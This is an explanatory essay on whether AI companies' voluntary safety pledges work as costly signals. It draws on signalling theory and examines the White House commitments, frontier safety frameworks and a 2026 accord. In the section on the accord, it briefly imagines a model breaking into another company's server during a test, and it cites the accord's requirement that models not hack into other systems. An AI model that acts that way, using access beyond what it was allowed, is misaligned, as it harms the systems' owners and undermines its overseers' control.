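# AI developers' public safety pledges as costly signals: when they create accountability

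## What makes a public pledge believable

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI company or political leader about what they will or will not do to handle the risks of advanced AI, made without any law requiring it. A company might pledge to check, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, or to stop work on a model that it cannot make safe. Most of the large developers have made such pledges since 2023, often alongside a government, and nobody can directly force them to keep their word.

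People who work on AI policy disagree about how much public safety pledges are worth. Some think that a company with a reputation to lose takes a risk when it makes a pledge, so the pledge is evidence of its intentions. Others think that a company loses nothing by making a pledge and almost nothing by breaking it, and will keep it only until doing so becomes a burden. Both groups draw on the theory of costly signals, which economists and international relations scholars developed to explain how a speaker with a reason to lie can still be believed.

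### The same words from two different firms

Suppose one AI developer would delay a profitable release for months if its tests showed that the model was dangerous, and another would not. Both can publish the same paragraph promising to delay. Neither a regulator nor an engineer choosing between their job offers could tell the firms apart by reading it. They would find out only after one of the firms had built a dangerous model.

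A careless firm also has reason to publish a safety pledge. If people believe the pledge, the firm may win customers or delay new regulation, whether or not it intends to keep its word.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) concludes that an AI company's declared commitment to behave ethically cannot, on its own, signal ethical intent. It could do so only if the companies that made such declarations reliably behaved ethically. Rosenstock judges a signal by how hard it would be to send without doing what it stands for, and a company can easily publish a paragraph on its website without behaving ethically. Companies can send easy signals without changing much of what they do, but costly ones may leave them unable to compete.

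### Why a diploma can be informative

The standard account of how signals work comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until well after hiring. The employer can see other characteristics, including some the applicant cannot choose, such as age, and some the applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education. Spence used the word "signals" only for the second kind.

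An employer can infer ability from a diploma only if education costs capable people less than it costs others. Spence's definition of cost includes time and mental strain. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage on offer in the same way, and employers could not use the diploma to tell applicants apart.

Spence's own example has two groups of workers. Members of one are worth 1 to the employer and members of the other are worth 2. Acquiring an amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer guesses that anyone with at least some level *y\** is worth 2, and pays them 2; everyone else gets 1. Nobody has a reason to study past *y\**, or to study a little and stop short of it. So each worker compares two options:

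- A less productive worker stays away from education if 1 > 2 − *y\**.
- A more productive worker studies up to *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1.

Both inequalities hold when *y\** lies between 1 and 2. At *y\** = 1.5, a capable worker nets 1.25 by studying, which beats 1, while a less capable worker would net only 0.5. Only the capable workers study, so the employer's guess is always right and the employer has no reason to revise it. If *y\** is lowered to 0.8, a less capable worker nets 1.2 by studying, so everybody studies, and the employer is soon paying 2 to workers whose work is worth less than that on average.

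Education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive, and it informs the employer only because it costs less capable workers more. The lower bar failed even though studying still cost those workers twice as much as the others, so a difference in cost is not enough. The cost to a pretender must also exceed what the pretender would gain by succeeding.

Most of the argument about AI pledges depends on two definitions. A **costly signal** is a statement or action that informs others because a sender who did not mean it would lose too much by sending it. **Cheap talk** is a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not they mean it, so listeners learn little from it.

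Like cheap talk, a pledge costs nothing to write. Spence wrote that signalling costs stand in for the reputation that more prominent players have. The job applicants in his model were numerous and seldom in the market, so they had no chance to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers can build one because they are few, prominent and make announcements often. Any cost of a pledge therefore probably comes later, from people who remember what the developer promised.

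### Audience costs

Political scientists had already studied penalties of that kind in leaders who threaten war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a contest in which each leader chooses, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down in public suffers a political penalty at home, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Because a bluffing leader wants to avoid that growing penalty, each side can learn something about the other's real preferences by watching whether it keeps going. In the model, observable military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has started, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

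An **audience cost** is the loss a sender suffers when people who heard a pledge punish its breach.

*International Crises and Domestic Politics*, a 1998 article, offers an explanation for why an audience would punish a leader who fails to follow through, using a model that links the crisis to the next election. Voters cannot observe a leader's ability, so they judge it from how the crisis turned out. In that model, a leader's declarations, which would otherwise be cheap talk, deter an enemy only when the leader would suffer at home for failing to follow through. The same statement can therefore be cheap talk from one speaker and a costly signal from another, depending on whether the speaker would suffer for not acting on it.

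*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs that they will incur if they break a commitment, and they sink costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) traces both ideas to Spence's work and expands the list to four mechanisms. A published safety pledge mostly ties a developer's hands, while hiring a large testing team before anyone asks for one is closer to sinking costs.

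A pledge can be a costly signal without hurting the company that makes it. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but may be costless to an honest one. A company that keeps its promise never faces the penalty for breaking it. A pledge's credibility depends on what a company that did not mean it would stand to lose, so the complaint that a company "gave up nothing" by publishing one is weak evidence against it.

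Yoder's main argument is less encouraging for safety pledges, though. Fearon's leaders were issuing threats. They wanted rivals to think them more willing to fight. A safety pledge is a reassurance, in which the speaker wants others to believe that its goals are compatible with theirs, and Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder:

- Domestic audiences are often hawkish, and unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary. Experiments that Yoder cites found audience costs for assurances to be weaker than those for threats, or missing altogether.
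- A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. Its good behaviour while weak is a poor guide to its behaviour once strong.
- The usual ways of reassuring others carry a price even for the sincere. A state that disarms to show good faith is more exposed to everyone else.

Yoder writes about states, which differ from companies in many ways, but each point has a fairly obvious counterpart for companies. Investors may be pleased when a company drops a promise that was holding back a product. A young company that needs regulators' goodwill may behave differently once it is rich. A developer that holds back a model may lose ground to one that does not.

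Listeners learn little from cheap talk, but they can learn something. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled a threatened state that can arm, strike first or change its alliances, as well as stand firm or give way. When states have these additional options, cheap talk between diplomats can still change what states believe about each other's intentions.

### A worked example

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how these factors work together.

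Two firms are deciding whether to make the same pledge. Its **trigger** is the event that makes it apply, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. Five quantities matter:

- *B* = 10 is the gain from being believed.
- *T* is the cost of keeping the pledge once the trigger arrives. It is 6 for a careful firm and 30 for a careless one.
- *q* is the chance that someone detects a breach.
- *P* = 40 is the penalty if they do.
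- *R* = 25 is the **exit price**, meaning what it costs a company to withdraw or rewrite the pledge openly instead of breaking it.

*T* is lower for the careful firm because it would have done much of the safety work anyway and because it cares more about avoiding harm. This again meets Spence's condition that a signal costs more for a sender who does not mean it.

Suppose first that the trigger is certain to arrive. When it does, a firm can keep the pledge and lose *T*, break it and lose *qP* on average, or withdraw it and lose *R*. It chooses the option with the smallest expected loss, min(*T*, *qP*, *R*), so it makes the pledge when *B* exceeds that loss.

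| Setting | Careful firm (*T* = 6) | Careless firm (*T* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5, *R* = 25 | Cost 6: pledges and keeps it | Cost 20: does not pledge |
| *q* = 0.1, *R* = 25 | Cost 4: pledges and breaks it | Cost 4: pledges and breaks it |
| *q* = 0.5, *R* = 5 | Cost 5: pledges and withdraws | Cost 5: pledges and withdraws |
| *q* = 0.5, *R* = 25, trigger only 30% likely | Expected cost 1.8: pledges and would keep it | Expected cost 6: pledges and would break it |

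With an even chance of detection, anyone who hears the pledge can conclude that the firm making it is careful, as the pledge's defenders hope. A careless firm that made the pledge would lose least by breaking it, but its expected loss of 20 would still exceed the 10 it would gain, so it stays silent.

If the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected penalty drops to 4. That is less than the careful firm's cost of keeping its word, so it cheats too. (The model leaves out conscience. Staff who would refuse to go along with a breach would add to its cost.) Poor detection therefore encourages the careless firm to make a pledge it won't keep and also removes the careful firm's reason to comply. When the chance of detection, *q*, is between 0.15 and 0.25, both firms make the same pledge but only the careful one keeps it.

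The low exit price is, I think it fair to say, the least intuitive case.

Detection and the penalty for breaking the pledge are the same as in the first setting, but they have no effect because both firms rewrite the pledge when it starts to bind instead of breaking it. Both still get the benefit of having made it. The careful firm rewrites it to save only one unit of cost. If exit cost between 6 and 10 units, the careful firm would keep its pledge, while the careless firm would still pledge and later withdraw.

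A pledge can also fail to show which firms are careful when its trigger is uncertain. If the trigger has only a 30% chance of arriving, the careless firm's expected cost falls from 20 to 6, which is less than the 10 it gains from pledging, so it pledges too. It would stay silent only if the trigger were more than 50% likely. Better enforcement does not restore the signal. If someone detects every breach and no firm can withdraw, the careless firm's cheapest option after pledging is to keep its word at a cost of 30. With a 30% chance of the trigger, the expected cost is 9, still less than 10, so the firm pledges and listeners still cannot tell it from a careful one. The enforcement would, however, make it keep its word if the trigger came.

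The model holds *B* fixed, but in practice it would change. Spence's employer adjusts wages after seeing how earlier hires turned out, and listeners who see both kinds of firm pledge should likewise stop rewarding pledges. *B* might still stay above zero, because a firm that refuses looks bad once every rival has signed something. A larger *B* is not obviously better, either. At *B* = 25, the careless firm would pledge even in the first setting, because the reward for being believed would exceed the expected penalty of 20.

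### What has to be true for a pledge to count

A pledge's wording has to be clear enough for people to agree on what counts as a breach. If they cannot, *q* is low however closely anyone watches. The trigger has to be equally clear, particularly where the company itself decides whether it has been met. Vagueness may also be a sign of weak resolve. Yoder recounts Fearon's argument that when an honest sender loses nothing by sending a strong signal, a limited one suggests weak resolve, because a resolved sender would have gone as far as possible. The argument is weaker for safety pledges, because a sincere company may hedge simply because it does not know what *T* will be in three years.

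Outsiders also need some way to detect a breach, and much of what companies promise concerns tests and security measures inside their own walls.

A believable pledge also needs an audience that is able and willing to punish the developer for breaking it. The punishment, *P*, is usually whatever customers, employees, investors and voters do when they find out, rather than a fine, and some of them may do nothing. Yoder notes that an ally can punish a state for breaking its word only if the ally could credibly leave. Similarly, a customer with no comparable product to switch to has little power to punish a developer.

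A pledge is believable only if the company would face serious consequences for abandoning it. An **escape clause** lets a company relax a pledge under stated conditions, usually that a rival has not accepted the same limits. This reduces those consequences in advance. There may be good reasons to include such a clause, but it changes the pledge's value as a signal.

Finally, a pledge has to cost insincere firms more than sincere ones, and competition can remove that difference. If rivals caught up and the careful firm's *T* rose from 6 to 22, breaking the pledge would become its lowest-cost option in the first setting, as it is for the careless firm. The careful firm would then break even a pledge it had made sincerely before the rise.

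Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another. A penalty of 40 does not deter violations if no one can detect them, and even perfect detection does not help if a company can withdraw from its pledge without consequence.

### The main pledges since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented them as the companies' immediate first step. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

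The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House were promises of general good practice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who later scored the companies' compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight of them. They include attacking one's own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. They carried no penalties or monitoring, and Wang and colleagues note that the text gives no definite test of whether a company has done enough.

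In September 2023, companies began publishing **frontier safety frameworks**, which are policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards those models need. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks consist mostly of conditional promises. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company will add stated protections, and in many cases it will halt deployment or development if it cannot. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research group that first proposed such policies, covers twelve companies. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve provided for later changes to their policies.

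In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Zhipu.ai of China and Mistral AI of France, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The signatories also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is about as demanding as a voluntary pledge gets, but the same text lets the signatories change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, and withhold some information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

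The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of supervision: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers sets a capability level at which a company must stop.

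The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies added deadlines on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

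## The case that pledges can be costly signals

In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued that outsiders can learn something from such promises. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published their brief, *Decoding Intentions*, for policymakers who have to judge what rival governments and private AI developers intend, and who could enter a conflict by accident if they misjudge. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the brief soon got her into trouble there.

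"Decoding Intentions" defines costly signals as statements or actions that would make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. This definition is looser than Spence's because it requires only some loss from backing down, not a loss large enough to deter a liar. Suppose a company would win a large contract by making a pledge and lose only a little goodwill by breaking it. The pledge would meet the brief's definition, even though any careless company would make the same one.

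### Four kinds of cost

The four signalling mechanisms come from Quek, who derived them from two features of a signal's cost: whether the sender incurs it immediately or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender following through. Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands are two of the four combinations. The other two are **installment costs**, which the sender incurs later whether or not it follows through, and **reducible costs**, which the sender incurs immediately but can offset later by following through.

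| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Who imposes it | Example in the brief | Example from a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | Whoever heard the promise and minds | Public commitments to test AI models | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | The sender, by spending | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4 before release |
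| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | The sender, by continuing to pay | Long-running verification of AI systems | OpenAI's safety reports on successive models |
| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it offset if the sender follows through | The sender, by spending early | Investment in more interpretable AI models | Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models |

The brief also lists licensing and registration rules among the sunk costs. A company that buys a licence because the law requires one has shown nothing about its intentions, though such rules may reveal something about the government that adopts them.

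Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base that the United States has built in another country to show that it would defend that country. Building the base is a sunk cost. Some installments are unavoidable, as when closing the base would cost more than running it. Others are avoidable because the sender can stop paying, and Quek notes that these may need a further commitment to back them up. OpenAI's system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, are closer to the avoidable kind. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards and addenda for successive GPT-6 models, and each takes staff time. OpenAI could decide not to write the next one unless a law requires it.

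Quek gives bomb shelters as an example of a reducible cost. A government that builds them pays now but loses less if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could make a safety pledge more believable in the same way, because a company that can inspect its models will find it easier to keep a promise to release only safe ones.

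Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists one branch of this research among the company's main interests. It also says that some of the company's other safety techniques are often "economically valuable". Even a careless company would fund research that improves its product, because that research pays for itself whether or not the company keeps its pledges.

### Which costs people find convincing

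Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory. The description gave the threat a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and explained when X would pay it and whether X could get it back. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

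| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs became more convincing at each step from no cost to low cost to high cost. For the other mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than none. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs did persuade people, but high installment costs were not rated significantly more convincing than a costless threat, perhaps because people discount future costs.

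The rows are hard to compare. X bears no cost under any mechanism in the "no cost" column, yet the ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have influenced people as well. The participants were also judging a threat of war, which differs from a promise to be careful. Quek told them exactly how large the cost was, whereas the audience for an AI pledge has to work that out.

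If people judge companies in roughly the way the participants judged threats, a company that accepts a token penalty for breaking a pledge gains no more trust than one that accepts none. It might do better to deposit a modest sum that it gets back if it keeps the pledge. Bluffing may also work to some extent, since 54% of the participants who read about a threat with no sunk cost still found it credible.

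### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the four mechanisms to military AI, to the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies that build large language models. Among the companies, they compare OpenAI's publication of a system card alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. Both actions went beyond public statements.

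Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks welcomed its system card. *Decoding Intentions* suggests that the card did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which other customers were already using, and the paper presumes this is why OpenAI had not felt the need for such detailed testing.

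After ChatGPT's success, competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. *Decoding Intentions* finds the result strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentions complaints about copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled OpenAI's data, and how easily users got around its safety controls. It concludes that an action never meant as a signal can drown out a deliberate one.

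*Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic more favorably. It argued that Anthropic, by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. In the paper's view, Anthropic accepted a possible loss of future revenue to encourage better industry norms and did not expect to recover it through a larger market share. The paper classed this loss as an installment cost and judged that it had made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible.

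### How well the Claude example holds up

A delayed release can signal restraint only to people who know about it, and few people knew that Anthropic was delaying Claude at the time. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It published that account in March 2023. By then, it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

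Some people may have received private assurances. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post in an online AI forum, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the investor Dustin Moskovitz that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". The commenter names Moskovitz as the source. Senior staff apparently left other people in AI safety with a similar impression, though nobody could produce a quotation, and some longtime members of the field said they had never heard of it. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 Opus model in 2024, people in the field argued over whether the company had broken its word. They had no agreed text to check, so a developer loses almost nothing by breaking a private assurance of this sort.

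Anthropic handled a later case more openly. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview when it withheld the model from general release in April 2026.

It is also unclear how much the 2022 delay cost Anthropic. The brief mentions only potential losses, and Anthropic's account mentions none. With hindsight, Anthropic may have passed up the chance to be first in an enormous market. But a signal's value as evidence depends on what the sender thought it was giving up, and in the spring of 2022 that may have looked like very little. Even OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT that November. A young company might also hold back a chatbot because it lacked the staff or computing power to serve customers, and outsiders could not have distinguished this from restraint.

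The paper's label for the cost, "installment cost", doesn't quite fit either. The paper defines installment costs as fixed costs that cannot be offset over time. In the spring of 2022 the lost revenue was still in the future, as installments are, but it was not fixed, because Anthropic could have ended the loss any day by releasing Claude. By the time the public heard about the delay, the loss was in the past and therefore a sunk cost.

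The brief's general definition of a costly signal fits this case even less well, because it requires that the sender lose something by backing down. Anthropic had not publicly promised to withhold Claude, so it would have lost little or nothing by releasing the model early, and would probably have made money.

The example fits Spence's definition better, since waiting would have been more costly for a company that cared only about revenue than for a careful one. Anthropic showed that it had once been willing to give something up for caution. That is useful evidence from the company's track record, but it doesn't show that a public pledge can bind anyone.

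### When a bluffer has more to gain

A record of spending on safety may not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It examines Quek's four mechanisms and concludes that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited for this. An aggressive state has more to gain from looking restrained than a restrained one does, because it can wait until it is overwhelmingly strong and then attack. The money it had already spent on looking harmless would not affect that choice.

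Suppose two AI developers can each buy the same visible safety programme at the same price. Being trusted is worth 10 to the careful developer and 20 to the careless one, which plans to cut corners once regulators relax. Both buy the programme if it costs less than 10, but only the careless developer buys it if it costs between 10 and 20. Buying the programme can therefore single out the careful developer only if it costs that developer less, as with Spence's diploma.

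Tying hands can work in principle, but Patell and Guest argue that the penalty has to exceed what even a highly aggressive sender would gain by reneging, and they doubt that ordinary audience costs are that large. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that a state would recover if it kept its commitment and forfeit if it broke it. An escrow doesn't depend on anyone being angry enough to punish the sender, although the sum would have to be very large.

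Intentions also change when new people take over, or when the same people come to want different things as their power grows. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence about the much larger company of 2026.

Patell and Guest worry that a country with a decisive lead in AI might no longer need to care what other countries think. Companies are easier to restrain than such a country. Even a rich AI developer still has customers and answers to courts, so an audience can still penalize it after it has pulled ahead.

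### What the brief's authors concede

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat costly signals as one tool that governments must combine with others, according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. Signals can be noisy, and officials may misread them if they don't know enough about the technology. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments, so a step that looks costly to a diplomat may be routine for a firm.

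A sender can also incur costs by accident. The paper's example is American support for "democratic AI", which could alienate partners who do not share its principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

Safety pledges involve an awkward conflict between transparency and security. A company can make its promise to test for dangerous capabilities more believable by publishing details of the tests, but some of those details could help a rival or someone who wants to misuse the model.

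### Altman's objection and Toner's later views

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected strongly to the comparison with Anthropic. Futurism, citing the New York Times, describes an email in which he told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the brief as an academic paper. Senior OpenAI leaders, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her from the board.

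On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman instead, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within a week the company agreed to reinstate him under a new board that did not include Toner.

The brief probably did not cause Altman's firing. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's account that matters came to a head after the brief was published. In the podcast interview that Fortune drew on, she accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out. But she also said that the press had overplayed the brief, and that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when the dispute over it began. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

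The quarrel still gives the brief's argument some support. Altman would have had little reason to mind an obscure policy paper if opinions about OpenAI's safety record could not hurt the company, and he was thinking of a regulator in particular. But his first response was to reprimand the critic, which shows that a company can respond to such pressure without becoming any safer.

Toner's experience at OpenAI left her sceptical that AI companies can police themselves. In the same interview she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In May 2024 she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit,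 and that governments need to regulate AI companies.

Toner now leads CSET, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. Her later position is compatible with the brief, which was about judging a sender's intentions. A regulator might learn from a pledge which companies are more likely to be careful, and still need legal powers in case one of them breaks its pledge.

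## The case that AI safety pledges are cheap talk

Sceptics give four reasons to doubt that a regulator could learn much from a pledge. Vague wording makes a breach impossible to prove. The company that wrote the pledge also decides what it means. Companies get the benefits of pledging before anything tests the pledge. Careless firms have the most to gain from signing.

A pledge can have one of these faults without the others, and each needs a different remedy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test case because it is short and recent, and six companies with very different reputations signed the same text.

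### What the companies signed

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company.

Zuckerberg wrote the draft. Semafor and Politico reported that the idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Zuckerberg circulated the draft before a White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

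The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Its core is four layers of "controls and audits":

| Layer | What each company should do | What the signers left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems | What makes a control "robust", and how bad a result must be before work stops |
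| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much authority the team has over product staff |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who chooses the auditor, what standard applies and who sees the findings |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | How often it meets, and what happens if it fails to act |

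The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

### Vague wording

Two days after the signing, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay on the accord by Connor Martin. Martin used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. He objected most to the sentence that introduces the four layers, which begins "we believe each company should". He wrote that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show such a statement to be false. Martin would have used "will" or "shall".

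A signer that never hires an auditor has broken its word if it promised to hire one, but not if it said only that it believes companies should hire one, since people often fail to do what they believe they should.

Martin found the word "will" only near the end of the accord, where the companies promise that they will meet regularly. That promise is firmer, but a couple of meetings a year would probably satisfy it.

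His reading is slightly too harsh, because the accord closes with a stronger sentence. After calling the controls and audits critical, the signers add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that openly refused to hire an auditor would be breaking that commitment. But the accord gave no dates, so a company that had done nothing could always say it hadn't done so yet.

On 3 December, the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which removed that excuse for their internal teams and auditors (both due by the end of the month) and their minimum standards (due a month later). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists two further commitments from the same meeting. Each company is to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December, and to "aim to" have an independent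 board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

By law, a CFIUS agreement has to be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. Martin proposed judging the accord in the same way, and the test gives somewhat different results before and after the December meeting:

| Test | The accord as signed | With the December deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: would it reduce the risk? | Possibly, if companies did it well, but it leaves their commercial reasons to push ahead untouched | No change |
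| Verifiable: can anyone establish whether a company complied? | Hardly, without dates or definitions | Yes for whether an auditor or team exists, no for whether the controls are any good |
| Monitorable: does someone keep checking? | Only people whom the company appoints | Officials have dates to ask about, but no agency has a duty to ask |
| Enforceable: does a breach have consequences? | The accord contains no penalties | No change |

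The deadlines therefore considerably weaken the argument from vagueness. On 1 January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal would suggest that the company had missed the deadline. The deadlines do much less to clarify the controls themselves. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a complaint by Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, that the signers never defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. A company can meet the January deadline with a very low minimum standard.

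Uncertainty about the future may excuse vague wording on technical safeguards, but not on whether a company will hire an auditor, or by when.

### The company as judge of its own promise

Even a better-drafted pledge would not settle who decides whether a company has kept its word. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" partly because it lets AI firms define safety for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that the companies can set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

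The accord's signers promise to ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unintended ways", but nobody outside the company is responsible for judging whether a developer has kept that promise. After a model breaks into another company's server during a test, its developer could say either that the controls had failed or that they had worked, because staff noticed the problem and fixed it. The accord partly supports the second reading, since the signers also promise to identify and resolve issues promptly.

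A company that interprets its own promise can also rewrite it, as Anthropic eventually did with its pledge to pause.

The external auditor is the accord's main safeguard against this. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls it the most interesting feature and notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already rely on independent testing so that managers are not the only people judging their own controls. It adds that a regulator's rules prescribing every technical safeguard might soon become obsolete, whereas an auditor can judge whatever safeguards a company is using at the time.

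An AI auditor under the accord would have a weaker position than a financial auditor, though. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to standards the client did not write, and a listed company must publish their opinion. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, the AI companies may select their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow question and keep the answer private without breaching the accord.

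The accord's third layer mentions only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could satisfy with occasional visits from one. Some reports describe a stronger arrangement. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the signers agreed to let outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something goes wrong.

The December deadlines barely weaken this second argument. They require each company to hire an auditor and adopt standards, but the company still picks the auditor and writes the standards. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

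### Benefits before costs

A company gets most of the benefits of a pledge soon after making it. An engineer who accepts a job because of the pledge has already turned down other offers. A legislator who shelves a bill because of it may not get another chance to pass it for years. The pledge constrains the company only later, and only if keeping it conflicts with something the company wants more.

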